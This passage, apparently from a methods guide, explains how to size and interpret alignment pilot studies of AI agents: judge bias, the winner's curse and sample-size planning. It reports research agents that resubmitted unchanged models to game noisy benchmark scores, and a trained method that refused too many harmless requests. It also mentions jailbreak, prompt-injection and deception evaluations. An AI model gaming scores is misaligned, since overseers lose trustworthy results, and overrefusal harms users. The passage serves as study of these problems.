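
A separate 15-day experiment, in which half of the live traffic received guidance, provides better support. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, with a p-value of 1.4%. This outcome counts human actions rather than the detector's verdicts. Its unit is the session, although one engineer may account for many sessions. Wink probably helps, but the evidence is much weaker than the 0.003% figure suggests.

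### Which intervals work for small samples

Researchers who choose the right unit often have few observations, and many common statistical methods fail on small samples. Arawjo tested these methods on simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results, and measured how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true value.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single misbehaviour rate, and the invented pilot's intervals for single arms use this method. For a difference between two arms that share the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It uses only the items on which the arms disagree, and adds one to the count of disagreements in each direction before applying the usual formula.

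Suppose the team had run 15 different scenarios once in each arm. In five of them the agent misbehaved only without the intervention, and in one it misbehaved only with the intervention. The Bonett–Price method adds one to each of these counts and gives an interval for the drop in misbehavior from −7 to +54 points. If the counts had been four and zero, the interval would be −2 to +49. The drop is 27 points in both cases, but the second interval is narrower because the result is more consistent, with no scenario going the other way.

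Arawjo bases the warning against the bootstrap on these simulations. For paired yes-or-no results, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts on repeated samples of 20 items from a set of 120. Intervals from the most common bootstrap contained the true difference 88% of the time, and those from a version meant to improve on it did so only 82% of the time.

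Reliable intervals can require more data to tell prompts apart. In the same demonstration, Arawjo's software, evalstats, could rule out the worst of the eight prompts in only 3% of the 20-item samples. With 80 items, it did so in 97% of samples. Someone who picked the highest bar on a chart would have chosen an inferior prompt in 43% of the 20-item samples.

The software's minimum of 15 observations is partly a judgement call. In the simulations, controlling false positives without losing too much power was hardest at 15 observations, and Arawjo offers no guarantees below that number. The software also includes intervals for repeated runs of the same items, but Arawjo has not yet published a validation of them. The team has no well-tested method for five scenarios with three runs each.

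### How a judge's mistakes change the result

All the calculations so far assume that the graders are right. Suppose instead that an LLM judge catches 80% of the misbehaving runs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity). If the true rate is *p*, the judge will report:

0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

A true rate of 40% becomes a measured rate of 38%, and a true rate of 13% becomes 19%, so the judge's errors shrink the gap from 27 points to about 19. The team would need more than twice as many runs to detect the smaller gap with the same power.

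That case is harmless because the judge makes the same errors in both arms. Errors do more damage when a more careful tone in the intervention arm causes the judge to miss misbehavior. Suppose the paragraph has no effect and the true rate is 40% in both arms, but the judge catches only 50% of misbehaving runs in the intervention arm. The measured rates will then be 26% in the intervention arm and 38% in the control arm, a 12-point gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

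De la Fuente and Conmy ran into this problem. They measured misalignment as the average rate of misbehaviour in two kinds of simulated scenario, murder and exfiltration. They found that an earlier judge had flagged about twice as many murder cases as it should have, and that the size of the error differed between arms. They switched to another judge for every murder rate they report.

A judge can have this problem even when it agrees closely with human graders. Agreement measures how close the judge is to them on individual items, but even a small bias can distort a comparison if it mostly affects one arm. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range conventionally called almost perfect. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little noise, so its bias stands out more. For yes-or-no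 verdicts, the risk fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but in one case the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. The judges' average scores agreed reasonably well with those of human graders (kappa = 0.66). An ordinary test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.02%), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 47%).

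The bias can also hide a real effect. In a second example, which uses synthetic data, a new prompt makes an AI system's feedback better but shorter, and the judge prefers long answers. On a 25-point scale, the judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points below the old one. After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the new prompt scores 1.43 points higher, close to the true improvement of 1.5.

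### Correcting the judge with human labels

The correction is called prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the runs that the judge has already scored, and the difference between their verdicts and the judge's on that sample serves as an estimate of the judge's bias:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled runs)

Suppose a main study has 100 runs per arm, and the judge flags misbehaviour in 38 control runs and 19 intervention runs. People then grade 30 runs from each arm. Among the 30 control runs, they find misbehaviour in 12 and the judge flagged 11, so the corrected rate is 41%. Among the 30 intervention runs, they find it in 4 and the judge flagged 6, so the corrected rate is 12%. The correction widens the gap between the arms from 19 points to 29.

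The method also accounts for uncertainty in the correction, which is considerable with 30 labels. A team that only subtracted the estimated bias and treated all 100 scores as exact would get an interval that is too narrow. Arawjo's version gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly.

Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 items per arm, and the software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. Researchers must choose the items at random and tune the judge on different data, because a judge tuned on the labelled items will look more accurate than it is. A hand-graded pilot is a good source of tuning data, as long as its trajectories are not used in the correction.

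The judge improves precision only modestly unless its scores correlate strongly with those of human graders. With 30 human labels, 300 scored runs and a correlation of about 0.63, the result is about as precise as one from 47 human labels. Arawjo considers the judge not worth using if the correlation is below about 0.45.

This correction doesn't help a pilot with 45 trajectories, because the software needs at least 50 items to apply it and cannot yet combine it with repeated runs. The minimum of 15 labels per arm would also cover every trajectory. The team should have people grade all 45, which would cost about $450 if the trajectories are as short as the conversations in the earlier estimate.

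### Arms measured at different times

Results can shift from one batch of runs to the next, even with the same judge and scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy once measured two arms separately and found misalignment rates 8.3 percentage points apart. When they measured both arms together, the gap was 0.2 points. With 600 runs per arm, their usual number, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8.3 points in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The rate for their untrained base model also varied between batches, from about 40% to 46%.

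A drift of 8 points would be nearly a third of the effect in the invented pilot, and 15 runs per arm are far too few to detect it. Such a drift could easily happen if the team records its control runs, spends a week improving the paragraph, and then runs the intervention arm. In that week the provider may update the model, or the team may change its own software.

De la Fuente and Conmy now run the arms they want to compare in one session where possible. Otherwise they measure the base model again in every batch, and combine batches only if the base model's rate has stayed consistent. Their grading software outputs no rate if any call to the judge fails, so that missing verdicts aren't counted as good behaviour. For a pilot of 45 short runs, the simplest precaution is to run all three arms on the same day in random order, so that any drift affects them about equally.

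## Why do effects seen in pilots tend to shrink later?

Effects often shrink after a pilot because researchers mostly follow up the pilots that looked best, and those owe part of their success to luck. Similarly, a team that tries several versions of an intervention usually carries forward the one with the best score. Pilots also tend to run under more favourable conditions than later studies. Collecting more data corrects for luck, but not for scenarios that were too easy.

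### Promising pilots are often lucky ones

Suppose the added paragraph in the invented pilot works, and lowers the true misbehaviour rate from 40% to 30%. Because the control arm had six cases, the result would have been significant only if the arm with the added paragraph had none. That would have been a drop of 40 points, four times the true effect. With 15 runs per arm, the smallest drop that can be significant is 33 points, whatever happens in the control arm, so a pilot of this size cannot estimate a 10-point effect correctly and also be significant.

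Less demanding filters exaggerate too. The table shows the average result over many repetitions of this pilot, for a true drop of 10 points.

| Pilots that someone pays attention to | Share of all pilots | Average drop they show |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 10 points |
| Those where the intervention arm did better | 65% | 20 points |
| Those with a drop of at least 27 points, as in the invented pilot | 22% | 33 points |
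| Those with a significant drop | 3% | 48 points |

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin distinguish between errors of magnitude, where a significant estimate is too large, as in the last row, and errors of sign, where it points the wrong way. Here about 4% of significant results would wrongly show the paragraph making the agent worse.

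The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. If the true drop were 27 points, pilots that reached significance would still show an average drop of 46 points, which is less than double the true figure. In a study with 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only about an eighth. A main study sized to detect a pilot's inflated estimate would probably miss the true effect.

### An unselected pilot is imprecise but not inflated

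If researchers report and follow up every pilot, whatever it finds, the average estimate is correct (first row of the table). Single estimates still vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, but they are too low about as often as they are too high.

A reader therefore needs to know whether they would have heard about the pilot if it had gone badly. A team may shelve a disappointing pilot without mentioning it, or a funder may support only the applicants with encouraging numbers. If a team instead goes ahead because its runs finished and its graders agreed, regardless of the estimated effect, this kind of selection does not inflate the estimate.

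Readers can also do the selecting themselves, by taking an interest in a pilot because it found 27 points. One safeguard is to combine the estimate with what seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose a reader thinks that the effects of added paragraphs average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The pilot's own standard error is about 15 points, so, using the bell curve as an approximation, the reader's best estimate is:

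27 × 10² / (10² + 15²) ≈ 8 points

The answer depends heavily on the reader's expectations, and someone with good reasons to expect large effects would shrink the estimate less.

### Pilots run under kinder conditions

Even an accurate pilot can overstate later effects if the intervention had advantages that the larger study will lack. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases in pilot versus efficacy/effectiveness*, call these advantages generalisability biases. They found 39 pilots of childhood obesity programmes that had led to a larger published trial of the same or a similar programme. Three reviewers independently checked each pair of studies for nine biases. The team then compared the biases with the change in effect size from pilot to trial, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

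Four of the nine went with a clear fall in the effect:

| What differed between pilot and larger trial | Pairs affected, of 39 | Associated fall in effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who delivered the programme | 19 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
| How long it lasted | 15 | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| How much support the people delivering it received | 13 | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.64 |
| How researchers measured the outcome | 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.63 |

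The other five concerned the choice of outcomes (6 pairs), conclusions that ignored the direction of the result (3), the people taking part (3), the intensity of the programme (1) and the setting (none).

A fall of a third of a standard deviation is larger than what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The invented pilot's drop from 40% to 13% is an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations on a standard conversion. Subtracting 0.34 would leave a drop from 40% to about 22%. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, since an obesity programme is no guide to how much a prompt's effect will shrink.

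Beets and colleagues also give examples from earlier obesity research in which several features changed at once. In the first test of one school programme, a specialist teacher gave 19 lessons over 10 months, and the researchers used objective measures. In the next, ordinary class teachers gave 6 lessons over 7 weeks, and the outcomes were self-reported. If the second test shows a smaller effect, the first result may still be accurate for the version tested. In another case, a clinical psychologist who had helped write the materials led the sessions at first, and facilitators with four days of training took over later.

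These changes occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. Also, nobody assigned the biases at random, and the figure for measurement is based on four pairs.

Some researchers deliberately run pilots under ideal conditions. ORBIT, a framework for developing obesity treatments, recommends starting with highly selected participants and moving to typical ones only if the treatment succeeds. This helps weed out bad ideas, because a treatment that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work under ordinary ones. Beets and colleagues object that success under ideal conditions can lead researchers to start a large trial too early. Both points seem right, since such a pilot can give good reason to stop but provides little evidence of how large the effect will be in ordinary use.

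### Shrinkage without any of the listed biases

In *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping team repeated the exercise in other fields, looking at interventions on smoking, alcohol, violence between people and sexually transmitted infections. They found 69 pairs of studies and could analyse 47.

| Bias in the pair | Average change in effect size from pilot to larger trial |
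|---|---|
| In the pilot only | −0.38 |
| In both studies | −0.19 |
| In neither | −0.24 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since effects shrank less when the larger trial kept the pilot's advantages. The last row is more surprising, because effects fell by 0.24 even where the reviewers found no bias, and those larger trials kept only 33% to 49% of the pilot's effect. So most of the fall in the first row might have happened even without bias. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues call the difference small, and they found no link between the biases and whether the larger trial reached significance.

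The winner's curse plausibly explains much of the rest. Every pilot in these pairs was followed up, and researchers are more likely to follow up an encouraging result. Differences that the reviewers did not look for could also have contributed, and this kind of data cannot separate the two explanations.

Effects generally declined from the pilot to the larger study, but interventions that the research team delivered in both studies were slightly more effective in the larger one.

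Von Klinggraeff and colleagues suspect that funding encourages these biases. Grant reviewers prefer significant preliminary results, and a young researcher may need a large grant within five years to get a permanent post. That leaves little time to retest an intervention under harder conditions.

### What might correspond to these biases in agent research

Alignment pilots can have similar advantages. The following comparisons are analogies, and the figures from health research do not carry over to them.

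| Health research | Possible counterpart in an agent pilot |
|---|---|
| An expert delivers the programme | The authors tune the prompt by hand for one agent, and later users paste it into theirs unchanged |
| Staff receive extra support | The authors watch the runs and repair tools or instructions as problems come up |
| The programme's length changes | Pilot runs take a few minutes, while real tasks take hours and push the added paragraph far back in the agent's context |
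| The participants are unusual | The team tests one model, often the one it used while writing the prompt |
| The setting is unusual | The scenarios are simple and have one obvious temptation |
| The outcome measure changes | The authors grade the pilot by hand, and an LLM judge grades the main study |

The invented pilot probably has most of these features. Its team wrote the paragraph, the scenarios and the definition of misbehaviour, so the paragraph may fit those five scenarios unusually well. For example, an instruction to report failed checks will look very effective if every scenario involves a failed check, but it may do nothing about an agent that skips the check.

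These features are easier to remove than their counterparts in medicine or education. In an afternoon, an alignment team can ask a colleague to write five new scenarios or rerun the pilot on a second model, whereas a school programme cannot hire a specialist for every class. An effect might also grow after the pilot if a later team writes a better prompt.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Agents are cheap to run, so teams rarely test just one prompt. Suppose the team tries 15 wordings of its paragraph, each in 15 runs, and none has any effect. The true misbehaviour rate is 40% with every wording, but with the luckiest one the agent would misbehave in only 2.8 of 15 runs on average, an apparent drop of 21 percentage points. The chance that at least one wording would match or beat the invented pilot's 2 of 15 is about 34%, compared with 2.7% for a single wording chosen in advance.

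The usual p-value assumes a single comparison, so it would be badly wrong for the winning wording. If the team ran that wording another 15 times, they should expect about six cases of misbehaviour again.

Larger tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. Suppose 150 equally good methods each answer 200 benchmark questions, and each has a 50% chance of behaving well on any question. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 9 percentage points too high on average.

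### What automated researchers found, and how it held up

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran searches of this size in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to fix ten kinds of misalignment in small open-weight models. These included deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads.

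Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the score to choose what to try next. The agents could see one another's scores but not the test questions. They tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem, and the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

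Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of these cases were such resubmissions. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of the resubmissions reached the top three before the researchers excluded it.

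To address this, they kept some tests out of the search. For each problem, they held back one benchmark that the agents never saw, then used it to choose among the leading methods, so it became part of the selection too. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns and a judge scores the worst of it from 1 to 10. They had not selected any method by its Petri score, so luck in the earlier rounds could not inflate that score.

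Most of the improvements were real. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems, and the chosen methods did better under Petri in almost every comparison. But a further test on two of the problems showed that the ranking among the better methods was much less informative. The test used 100 three-turn audits per method, and lower scores are safer.

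| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. The method near the bottom had improved on the benchmarks but behaved worse than the untrained model. Luck may explain part of this, but Chen and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as a limit on how much safe behaviour a small model can learn. With only four methods to compare for each of two problems, they leave the question open.

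Selection can also favour a method whose gain is real but narrow. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there. The method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and −12% on another, where it did slightly worse than no training. It did transfer to a fourth benchmark, where the paper's chart shows a gain of 69%. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. On benchmarks they had not seen, their winning methods' average scores stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

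More runs on the same benchmark would show whether a score was lucky, but it takes a different test to show whether a gain is limited to that benchmark. A search can also find methods that score well in unwanted ways. In a week-long search on a larger model, the method with the highest safety score, 48 out of 100, refused too many harmless requests. The best method that passed the check for excessive refusals scored 22.

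A small team can use the same remedy by choosing a wording with its first five scenarios and then comparing that wording with the control on new ones. If the team then edits the wording and reuses the new scenarios, they become part of the search, and the team needs another set.

### An alignment project whose early findings changed

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested one idea in a tiny pilot and then in four larger studies. Iatrogenesis is harm that a treatment causes. In each simulation, ten AI agents played residents of a facility who came under growing pressure to take part in coercion. Fukui varied how many of the ten had a safety prompt and computed a "collective pathology" index from their conversation. The index rises with sexual content and private monologue, and falls with protective speech.

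The pilot had 22 runs, all in Japanese, with two at each of eleven proportions of agents with the safety prompt. It suggested four hypotheses, including that the effect would change abruptly past some threshold. None held up in the first main experiment, which had 150 runs. The threshold hypothesis failed again in a later study of 1,174 runs.

In the main experiment, the safety prompt lowered the index in English, as intended, but unexpectedly raised it in Japanese, which Fukui calls alignment backfire. The paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the methods section describes this one as exploratory. The table compares groups where every agent had the safety prompt with groups where none did. Effects are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less pathology.

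| Comparison | Runs per group | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (+0.06 to +1.92) |
| Same model, third study | 15 | −2.72 | +0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to +0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | −0.62 (−1.64 to +0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to +0.68) |

The first Japanese interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The estimate was smaller when the comparison was repeated on the same model, and it had the opposite sign in the other two models. The first English estimate was much larger, and the effect had the same direction in every later test, though it was weaker in the other models. Some figures in the paper's supplementary tables conflict with its text, so the second row is only approximate.

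The third study also tested a correction. Fukui predicted in advance that telling agents to address one another by name would lower the index in Japanese. The agents did use names more often, but the index rose by 0.33 compared with the safety prompt alone (interval −0.41 to +1.16). The prediction failed, though the interval also includes a moderate benefit. With an English version of the instruction, the index was significantly higher than with no safety prompt (p = 4%). Fukui concludes that the correction caused harm, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

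Even an effect measured in a simple technical check can shrink later. Before adding the two other models, Fukui ran each candidate three times per condition to check that the safety prompt increased protective language by at least 20%. One candidate failed, and its replacement passed. In the main runs, both chosen models fell short of 20% in both languages, with changes from −26% to +17%. Fukui interprets this as a sign that models respond to the prompt in different ways. A simpler explanation is that three runs were too few, and that selecting models on those runs favoured ones that had passed by chance.

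The 1,174-run study shows how selection can create a pattern out of noise. Fukui sorted 16 languages into two groups of eight by whether the index rose or fell in the first stage. A test on those same first-stage changes then found that the groups separated perfectly (p < 0.1%), as any 16 numbers sorted by sign would. When the analysis added intermediate proportions of agents with the safety prompt, the group that was supposed to get worse showed no significant change, while the other group still improved.

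### What is missing for alignment research

These two projects show that early results in alignment can shrink, reverse or survive, but not how much a typical result shrinks. Chen and colleagues tested their own winners within one project, and Fukui followed a single line of experiments with small groups and an unusual outcome measure. To estimate typical shrinkage, researchers would have to match many alignment pilots with later studies of the same interventions, as Beets and colleagues did for obesity. They would also need to include pilots that nobody followed up, because a sample of only successful pilots would be biased by the winner's curse.

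Alignment researchers could fill that second gap more easily than medical researchers can. If a team has kept its prompts, scenarios and grading rules, and the model is still available, someone else can rerun an abandoned pilot with ten times as many trajectories. Rerunning a random sample of pilots, promising or not, would measure how much of the shrinkage comes from luck. Repeating those pilots with new scenarios and other models would then show how much comes from favourable conditions.

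## How should the next study be sized and planned?

A team should plan its main study around the smallest improvement that would change a decision (the smallest effect of interest), rather than the improvement it saw in the pilot. In the invented example, planning around the pilot's result gives about 39 runs per arm, while detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 353. Most teams can complete that many short agent runs, but they may struggle to write enough scenarios.

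### What happens if the team plans on 27 points

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of runs per arm, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true misbehaviour rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The formula treats runs as independent.

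With the pilot's rates of 40% and 13%, *n* is about 39 runs per arm (or 46 with the more cautious Fisher's exact test). If the intervention lowers the rate only from 40% to 30%, the team needs about 353 runs per arm, and a study with 39 per arm has only 15% power. A single run in the pilot can also change the planned size a lot. If three runs in the intervention arm had misbehaved instead of two, the formula would give 78 runs per arm, and if only one had, it would give 21.

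Suppose the true drop is 10 points, and many teams each run a pilot with 15 runs per arm and size their main study from the result. About 35% of them see no drop, so they have no effect size to plan from. About 50% plan a study with less than 80% power, and only 15% plan one that is large enough. In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006), Kraemer and colleagues warned clinical researchers that sizing studies this way would most likely lead them to abandon studies worth doing or run underpowered ones. NCCIH also lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations as a misuse of pilots. Kraemer and colleagues still supported pilots for other purposes.

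A limited budget makes the problem worse. The main studies in this example have an average power of about 45%, but this falls to about 29% if no team can afford more than 250 runs per arm. The well-powered studies are not run, because they are planned from small effect estimates, which call for large samples. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias and found that it leaves main studies underpowered even without publication bias.

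*How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) treats the calculated sample size as an estimate with its own error. The formula divides by the square of the estimated effect, so a pilot that happens to find almost no effect produces an enormous sample size. Liu and Yamamoto prove that, under mild assumptions, the estimated sample size has no finite average over repeated pilots. Estimates of power are also poor. In one of their simulations, a planned study of 900 people has about 96% power to detect a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but estimates of that power from pilots of 50 people are about 20 percentage points too low on average, with a standard error of about 35 points.

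They also show that the calculation gives no information beyond the pilot's p-value and sample size. If *z* is the pilot's effect divided by its standard error, the planned study is always 7.85/*z*² times as large as the pilot. For the invented pilot, *z* is 1.73, which gives 2.6 × 15 = 39. Researchers often do this calculation only when a result looks promising but isn't significant, with *z* between 1 and 2. In those cases the planned study must be about 2 to 8 times as large as the pilot, a range the team could have worked out before running the pilot.

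Even so, the practice is common. Among 580 political science studies registered in 2024 that discussed their sample size, Liu and Yamamoto found 84 that took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, points out that using a published effect is no safer, because published effects tend to be too large.

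### A plan that broke when the pilot found nothing

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether people cooperate less when they believe one member of their group is an AI. In each group, three people and a bot played ten rounds of a game in which each player could put up to 100 tokens into a shared pot. The bot was labelled as a human in some groups and as an AI in others.

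The researchers had preregistered a plan to calculate their sample size from the effects in a pilot. Those effects turned out to be close to zero, so the calculation gave an unrealistically large number of participants. They instead aimed for a sample that could detect a difference large enough to matter, and ended up with 236 people.

This worked reasonably well. The researchers set the smallest effect of interest at 5 tokens, and an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, showed that the label's effect was smaller. But they did not preregister the threshold, so readers can't tell whether they chose it before they knew that their data could rule out effects larger than about 4 tokens. If they had started with the threshold, a pilot effect near zero would not have disrupted the plan.

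### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

This number depends on the intervention's downsides and on what someone would do with the answer, so no formula can supply it. An added paragraph of instructions has almost no downside, so a drop of 5 points might be worth having. A method that makes the agent slower, or makes it refuse more legitimate requests, would have to produce a larger drop. Naqvi and colleagues advise researchers to state the difference they are targeting and their basis for it, such as expert judgement or the decision that the result will inform.

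The choice has a large effect on the size of the study. The table assumes a misbehaviour rate of 40% without the intervention.

| Drop the study is planned to detect | Runs per arm | Power if the true drop is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,468 | over 99.9% |
| 10 points | 353 | 80% |
| 15 points | 149 | 44% |
| 20 points | 78 | 26% |
| 27 points (the pilot's result) | 39 | 15% |

A study should be large enough to detect the smallest effect the team would act on. If the team would use an intervention that reduced misbehaviour by 15 points, a study planned to detect a 20-point reduction is too small. A team with a small budget will be tempted to say it only cares about large effects, so a reader can ask whether it would really turn down the 15-point reduction.

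In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras set the margin at 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and repeated the analysis with margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. Running models in a loop of reasoning and tool use lowered their safety scores by 0.8 points. With more than 60,000 scored evaluations, that drop was statistically significant but also reliably smaller than 2 points, so Gringras could call it practically negligible. Most agent experiments couldn't include enough runs to use the same margin. To detect a 2-point drop from 40%, the invented team would need about 9,300 runs per arm.

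### What the team can take from its pilot

The formula also needs the baseline rate, which can be estimated from the pilot. Its 6 misbehaving runs out of 15 are compatible with a true rate between 20% and 64%. How this uncertainty affects the required sample size depends on how the team has defined its smallest effect of interest.

| True rate without the intervention | Runs per arm to detect a 10-point drop | Runs per arm to detect a drop of one quarter |
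|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 903 |
| 40% | 353 | 353 |
| 55% | 389 | 203 |
| 64% | 376 | 147 |

Detecting a 10-point drop never requires more than 389 runs, whatever the baseline, so a team can plan for 389 and pay only 10% more than it would for 353. Detecting a relative drop requires many more runs when the baseline is low, so a team that wants to cut misbehaviour by a quarter should first measure the baseline more precisely. If another 100 control runs showed 40% misbehaviour, the interval would narrow to between 31% and 50%. Those runs would cost about $200 before grading.

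Even a careful plan can get the baseline wrong. Gringras assumed that models would answer safely 90% of the time, and calculated that with 500 cases per group, the smallest detectable drop would be about 5.8 points. But on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, only 34% of answers were safe. By the same formula, the smallest detectable drop there was about 8 points.

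For an outcome measured on a scale, such as a severity score from 1 to 10, the team needs a standard deviation instead. Liu and Yamamoto think typical pilots in political science are large enough to estimate it precisely. A pilot of 45 is borderline, because the true standard deviation could be 27% higher than the estimate, and the main study would then need about 60% more runs.

The pilot is least useful for estimating how similar runs of the same scenario are, because it has only five scenarios. The team would do better to take that estimate from larger studies.

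### Why stop at 45 runs?

With two arms of 353, the main study has 706 runs, which would cost about $1,400 at $2 a run. A medical team runs a small pilot because a full trial costs around £1.2 million. That reason doesn't apply to an alignment team with a cheap agent and a reliable automatic grader, so a reader may reasonably ask why it stopped at 45.

*Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) includes limited resources among six ways to justify a sample size. In alignment research, the scarce resource is often something other than runs.

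Hand grading and long tasks can each make a study much more expensive. Grading 706 trajectories by hand would take 353 hours and cost about $7,000, five times as much as the runs, based on the earlier estimate of $10 each for short conversations. With long tasks, the same number of runs would cost between $35,000 and $106,000 at the $50 to $150 per run reported for *FutureSim*.

Training runs can be even scarcer. If the models in both arms varied as much as Nadaf's three insecure-code models, a team would need about ten training runs per arm to detect a difference of 2 points, no matter how many answers it collected from each model. This estimate is unreliable because it is based on only three models.

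A team that has to stop early should state what its study could have detected, as Liu and Yamamoto recommend. With 15 runs per arm and a baseline misbehaviour rate of 40%, the invented pilot would reach significance only 78% of the time, even if the intervention eliminated misbehaviour.

### More scenarios or more repeats?

The easiest way for a team to add runs is to repeat the scenarios it already has. Because of the design effect, these repeats add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

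Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 coding-agent configurations ten times on the same 500 software tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a single pass is an unreliable basis for claiming an improvement of 2 or 3 points. But the agents' results on individual tasks were fairly consistent. One agent solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt and 16% on all five attempts. If every attempt had had the same 34% chance of success, it would have solved only 0.5% of tasks all five times. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between runs of the same task, and a stronger agent's figures imply about 0.7.

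Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task. That reduces the noise between runs, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a calculation by Miller in which collecting more responses lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, so repeats can be valuable. Planning the next study means deciding when to stop adding repeats and write another scenario.

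Suppose that every scenario runs *m* times in each of two arms. With *k* scenarios, the variance of the difference between the arms is proportional to:

[(1 − ρ)/*m* + (ρ − ρ′)] / *k*

As before, ρ is the correlation between runs of one scenario in the same arm, and ρ′ is the correlation between runs of that scenario in different arms. The gap between them reflects how much the intervention's effect varies from scenario to scenario. Repeats shrink only the first term, while new scenarios shrink both. If a scenario costs *C* to write and check, and a run costs *c* including grading, the cheapest number of repeats is:

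*m* = √[(*C*/2*c*) × (1 − ρ)/(ρ − ρ′)]

More repeats make sense when scenarios are expensive, runs are cheap, or the intervention works about equally well in every scenario. The table applies this to the invented team's main study, which is planned to detect a drop from 40% to 30%. It assumes $100 per scenario, $12 per run with hand grading, ρ = 0.5 and ρ′ = 1/3.

| Runs per scenario in each arm | Scenarios needed | Total runs | Total cost |
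|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 472 | $29,300 |
| 2 | 148 | 592 | $21,900 |
| 3 | 118 | 708 | $20,300 |
| 5 | 95 | 950 | $20,900 |
| 10 | 77 | 1,540 | $26,200 |

The formula gives 3.5 repeats, but any number from two to five costs nearly the same, so the team does not need precise values for the correlations. If an LLM judge did the grading and a run cost $2, the best number of repeats would rise to about nine and the total cost would fall to just under $11,000.

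Under these assumptions, the team needs at least 59 scenarios, no matter how many times it repeats each one. Running the original five a thousand times each would be enough only for a developer who wants to fix the specific failures found in those five.

Small variations on the first five scenarios are likely to behave much like the originals, in which case they count as repeats. This limits how much work a team can save by having a language model produce variations instead of writing 118 scenarios. Someone also has to check that each new scenario gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave.

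### Planned interim looks

A study sized to detect a 10-point drop will be larger than necessary if the true drop is 27 points. The team can avoid most of the extra data collection by planning an interim look, an analysis partway through the study with a rule for stopping early.

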